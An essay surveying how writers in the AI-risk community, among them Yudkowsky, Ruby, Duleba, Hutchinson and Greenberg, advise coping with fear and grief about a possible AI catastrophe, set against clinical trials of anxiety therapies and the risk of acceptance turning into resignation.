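Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he replies that going mad as the world ends is a cliché, and that he declines to write himself as a character who does so. He also tries to remember that the end of the world isn't about him, and he simply decides to stay sane.

He compares this decision to a trick he sometimes uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds, then lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He thinks that someone who keeps telling herself that anybody in her position would break down may be planning to break down without realising it.

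Yudkowsky doubts that many people can copy him. His methods concern what people do when they are distressed, and he doesn't claim that anyone can decide not to suffer. Daniel might use them to stop reading forecasts at three in the morning and still be anxious, and Ruth could follow them and still cry. Yudkowsky gives no probability of the world ending, though he writes as someone who expects it.

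A reader, Kaj Sotala, replied that the hard part may be knowing what a sane response would be. Someone whose life had meaning because the world would outlast him has no obvious plan once he stops believing that it will. Sotala was told to start with a plan of staying still and dying quietly, which is at least better than going mad, and to replace it with any better plan he could think of.

In an interview with Rodriguez (2026), Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, describes fear as an alarm that prepares people for a short burst of drastic action. Fear that goes on for months damages their health and judgement. Even an athlete who cares only about winning the Olympics doesn't train to her limit every day.

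Greenberg asks people to imagine a dial that controls how afraid they are. Rodriguez had felt that great fear was in proportion to the danger, but she realised that she would turn hers well down, though not to zero. The exercise is a good test of how much fear is useful, but it doesn't show how much the danger warrants.

His advice suits anyone who isn't certain of disaster, and he thinks those who are certain are overconfident. He points out that his grandfather had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world, and fought them anyway. The example shows that people can act well while they are afraid. It isn't evidence that the danger from AI will pass, because if a danger killed everyone, nobody would be left to tell such a story.

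Scammell and DivineMango include a passage by C. S. Lewis, who reminded readers that they were all going to die even without the atomic bomb. He wanted people to be doing sensible things, such as bathing the children, if the bomb came. Lewis was right that his readers would die anyway, but a war that killed everyone would also kill their children.

### Whether to look at the loss

In "A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom" (2025), the LessWrong writer Ruby compares his situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness and a few years to live, except that everyone is the patient. He had recently become a father and didn't know whether his daughter would reach adolescence. He lets the painful feelings stay while he gets on with meals, music and looking after her, because he finds that fighting them makes them worse. He won't seek comfort in false beliefs or distract himself to forget the danger.

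Ruby puts humanity's chance of surviving at perhaps 3 to 5 per cent, and he notices that he is tempted to round it down to zero. Certainty would be easier to bear than doubt, and if he had no hope, more bad news couldn't disappoint him. He tries to resist the temptation because he doesn't know enough to rule out a good outcome.

Gretta Duleba was a therapist before she joined MIRI. Her speech *For every ailment under the sun* offers advice for both anxiety and grief about a catastrophe she calls "possible, or maybe even probable". She tells listeners to separate what they can control from what they can't, act on the first, and accept the second, which means letting themselves grieve over it. She thinks existential risk is mostly beyond any one person's control.

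In *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), Duleba explains how she grieves. She pictures in detail the future she used to expect and reminds herself that it was only a prediction. Then she compares it with the world she now believes in, noticing what is worse and anything that is a relief. Anger, fear and sadness build up and subside. Afterwards she drinks some water, rests and gets on with her life, though she may need to repeat this another day. When she thinks of her three children's lives being cut short, the pain is so sharp that she can barely breathe, but she finds she can't feel it that intensely for long.

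Duleba may not have intended this, but her reminder about predictions would help Ruth, because if her daughter's long life was only a prediction, the catastrophe is too.

Michelle Hutchinson is warier of such feelings. In "Feelings about the end of the world", she writes that she can't bear the idea that her son might not grow up, and that she is afraid of breaking if she stares at it too hard. She still wants to know how likely the danger is, and suggests that someone who would go blind by staring at the sun should "use instruments to learn its brightness". She sees it as her duty to help improve the world, but not to feel sad about it. She writes about grief as well as fear, and assumes only that the chance of disaster is well worth worrying about. She isn't confident that humanity is even 99 per cent likely to survive.

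A friend comforted one mother by pointing out that AI might lengthen her son's life on average. Suppose that he would otherwise live to 85, and that AI gives him an 80 per cent chance of living to 150 and a 20 per cent chance of dying at 10. His expected lifespan rises to 122, but he is also far more likely to die as a child. A parent can reasonably take comfort in the longer average and still be terrified that their child will die young.

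Ruby thinks that a person who never thinks about doom is hardly better off than one who doesn't believe in it. Hutchinson recommends something slightly different. She reads the forecasts and tries only not to dwell on how they make her feel, whereas Paul, who heard noises outside his house, locked his bedroom door and avoided finding out whether there was a burglar.

### The same advice at 95 and 10 per cent

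These writers imagine readers with very different expectations:

| Advice | Mainly about | Chance of disaster it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| **"Death with Dignity"** | Hopelessness | Almost 100% |
| **"Unteachable Methods"** | Behaviour under distress | Not stated, but high |
| **"A Slow Guide"** | Grief | About 95% or more |
| **Duleba** | Grief and anxiety | Possible or probable |
| **Hutchinson** | Grief and anxiety | Probably more than 1% |
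| **Greenberg** | Anxiety | Anything short of certainty |

Suppose two friends, Priya and Tom, spend their Saturdays on a campaign to slow AI down. Priya is 95 per cent sure of a catastrophe before she retires, while Tom puts the chance at 10 per cent. Both read *Another Way to Be Okay*, where Duleba advises against doing all the work now and expecting a reward decades later. They decide to grieve for the future, stop paying into their pensions and give up the campaign.

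Priya had been crying for months, so grieving on purpose may help her sleep. By her own estimate, she has only a one in twenty chance of living to miss her pension. Tom puts his chance at nine in ten, so he has been mourning a future he will probably have. If the campaign was worth one bit of dignity, meaning it would double the odds of survival, giving it up lowers the chance of survival by nearly five percentage points, whichever of them is right about the odds. Priya at least gets some relief in return, but Tom wasn't grieving before he started mourning on purpose.

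Duleba would say that Tom had misread her. She wrote *Another Way to Be Okay* only for people who are already badly frightened, and she advises them to keep striving at something. But a person can be badly frightened by a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and could then reasonably think the essay was for him.

Reassurance has the opposite problem. If a friend tells them that things will probably be fine and that they should keep saving, Tom can agree, but Priya will think the friend is in denial and hasn't listened. Scammell and DivineMango point out that one post's advice not to change life plans much holds only if the chance of disaster in the near future is fairly small, perhaps below 40 per cent. A friend or therapist therefore needs to ask what someone expects before offering either kind of advice.

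### Treatments that clinicians have tested

Therapists often treat anxiety by asking patients to weigh the evidence for their fears. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who worry about existential risk, because they have usually considered the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. Jo recommends the method for AI anxiety. In Jo's example, a patient revises the thought "AI will completely replace my job" to the thought that AI may take over some tasks but the patient's judgement will still matter. That could help an office worker, but there is no similar thought for Daniel, who isn't worried about losing tasks to AI.

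A treatment aimed at intolerance of uncertainty seems more promising, because it doesn't require the feared event to be unlikely. The patient practises leaving things unsettled. She might write down what she expects to go wrong if she sends an email without rechecking it, then send it and see what happens and how she copes. In a trial that Robert Ladouceur and colleagues published in 2000, 26 people with generalised anxiety disorder had a treatment of this kind, 14 immediately and 12 after a wait. Afterwards, 20 of the 26 no longer met the criteria for the disorder. But in a later trial with 65 patients, Michel Dugas and colleagues (2010) found the treatment only marginally better than relaxation training.

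Daniel can't test his fear of extinction the way the patient tests her fear about the email. But he could go a week without looking up new forecasts to find out whether he can cope with not knowing the latest number. That might improve his sleep without changing his mind about AI.

Acceptance and commitment therapy asks patients to make room for painful thoughts and feelings while they do what matters to them. Jo gives the example of replacing "I will fail because of AI" with "I am currently having the thought" that I will fail because of AI. The new wording leaves open whether the thought is true. Ruby says his approach comes from this family of therapies.

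In 2015 Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues combined 39 randomised trials of acceptance and commitment therapy, with 1,821 patients who had mental disorders or physical health problems. The therapy did better than the control conditions by 0.57 standard deviations, which means the average treated patient did better than about 72 per cent of the control group. It was not significantly better than established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

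Many patients in such trials have fears that are out of proportion to the danger. Cancer survivors are closer to Daniel's position, because their cancer may come back. Phyllis Butow and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 222 survivors who were very afraid of this to relaxation training or to a therapy that drew partly on acceptance and commitment therapy. The therapy reduced their fear more than the training did, and the difference was still there six months later. So therapists can relieve fear of a real and uncertain danger without showing that the danger is small. But survivors have doctors who look for signs of the disease and may be able to treat it, while Daniel has no comparable monitoring.

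Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has studied how young people cope with climate change without therapy. In 2012 she reported on 293 twelve-year-olds. Some played down the problem, some concentrated on what they could do about it, and some used what she called meaning-focused coping, which includes trusting that scientists and other people are working on a problem and seeing reasons for hope alongside the danger. Children who coped in this last way tended to be more satisfied with their lives and more engaged with the environment. Those who concentrated on solving the problem were engaged too, but tended to have more negative feelings, perhaps because a child can't solve climate change.

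The children answered these questionnaires only once, so happier children may simply find it easier to be hopeful. The strategy may also suit climate change better than AI. A child who trusts climate scientists can learn from them that cutting emissions would help. Ruth could look to AI researchers for the same comfort, but one of them, Jurkovic, wrote the letter that made her cry.

None of these studies was about AI. Jo proposes cognitive behavioural therapy, acceptance and commitment therapy and meaning-centred therapy for people with AI anxiety, but says studies of treatment are still limited. The case for using these therapies to treat fear of an AI catastrophe therefore rests on how well they work for other fears.

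### When acceptance becomes resignation

Ladish complained that "dying with dignity" makes him think of a patient who is at peace and has stopped fighting. Yudkowsky had anticipated this, and called it ridiculous to read the phrase as an instruction to accept certain death, since giving up wouldn't improve the odds. Greenberg replies by defining acceptance as no longer rebelling mentally against the facts. A patient can accept that she will probably die and still do everything she can to improve her chances. Ruby accepts his feelings but still wants to change the situation that causes them.

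These replies show that people can accept their feelings or the odds without accepting the outcome, though they may not always manage to keep these kinds of acceptance separate. One of Duleba's readers recommended accepting everything but warned against becoming so accepting that one never acts. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. Yudkowsky's own pessimism hadn't made him passive, since he went on to write a book with Soares, published in 2025, that called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

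Priya could watch what she does as well as how she feels. If she is calmer and still goes to the campaign on Saturdays, she probably hasn't resigned herself. If she has stopped going, she should ask whether she has learned something new about the campaign's chances or just feels better staying home.

### Acting in order to feel better

Some of the roughly 80 people in Greenberg's survey, who worked on problems such as AI safety and animal welfare, said they had become less anxious once they began doing something concrete. They may have been right, but people who felt worse doing the work might have left it before the survey. In a study of 284 American students and other young adults, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found that climate anxiety had a weaker link with depression among those who took part in collective action. They found no such pattern for individual action. This fits the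 idea that company helps, though people who are less depressed may also find it easier to join a group.

An activity can relieve anxiety without reducing the danger. A man who spends every evening arguing about AI online may feel that he is doing his part. Scammell and DivineMango describe a controversial post by the writer Valentine, who claimed that much of the discussion of AI risk on LessWrong was an addictive way of avoiding emotional pain. Desperate people may also do harm. A reader of Ladish's essay observed that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem.

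Duleba used to help people with their relationships. She was open about the purpose of this work and never claimed that it would do anything about AI. She thinks such work is still worthwhile because it improves people's lives in the time they have. That seems right as long as nobody mistakes it for prevention. A person who wants to do both could ask whether she would still choose a project if it did nothing for her mood.

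### Private treatment for a public danger

In *Capitalist Realism* (2009), the cultural theorist Mark Fisher objected to what he called the privatisation of stress, in which people treat socially caused distress as a fault in their own minds or brains. The same objection applies here. If companies are building something that may kill everyone, it seems odd to send frightened people to therapists and let the companies carry on.

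In a review, Jo writes that when AI threatens people's jobs, individual therapy alone may be insufficient, and employers should also consider retraining, support and changes to the work itself. Jo doesn't suggest anything comparable for people who fear extinction, a threat that governments, rather than employers, would have to address.

It is possible to treat a person and also address the cause. A doctor whose patient has asthma because he lives beside a motorway can prescribe an inhaler and also write to the council about the traffic. Without the inhaler, the patient may be too ill to go to the council meeting. Macy's workshops tried to treat people and address the cause in one weekend.

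The objection applies more strongly to the habit of sorting problems by what one person can control. Suppose a million people fear an AI catastrophe, and each correctly concludes that she can't prevent it alone. If they all accept it for that reason, they give up whatever they might have achieved together. Duleba encourages anyone who can usefully work on the danger to do so, but a person can't tell whether she can by considering only what she could do alone.
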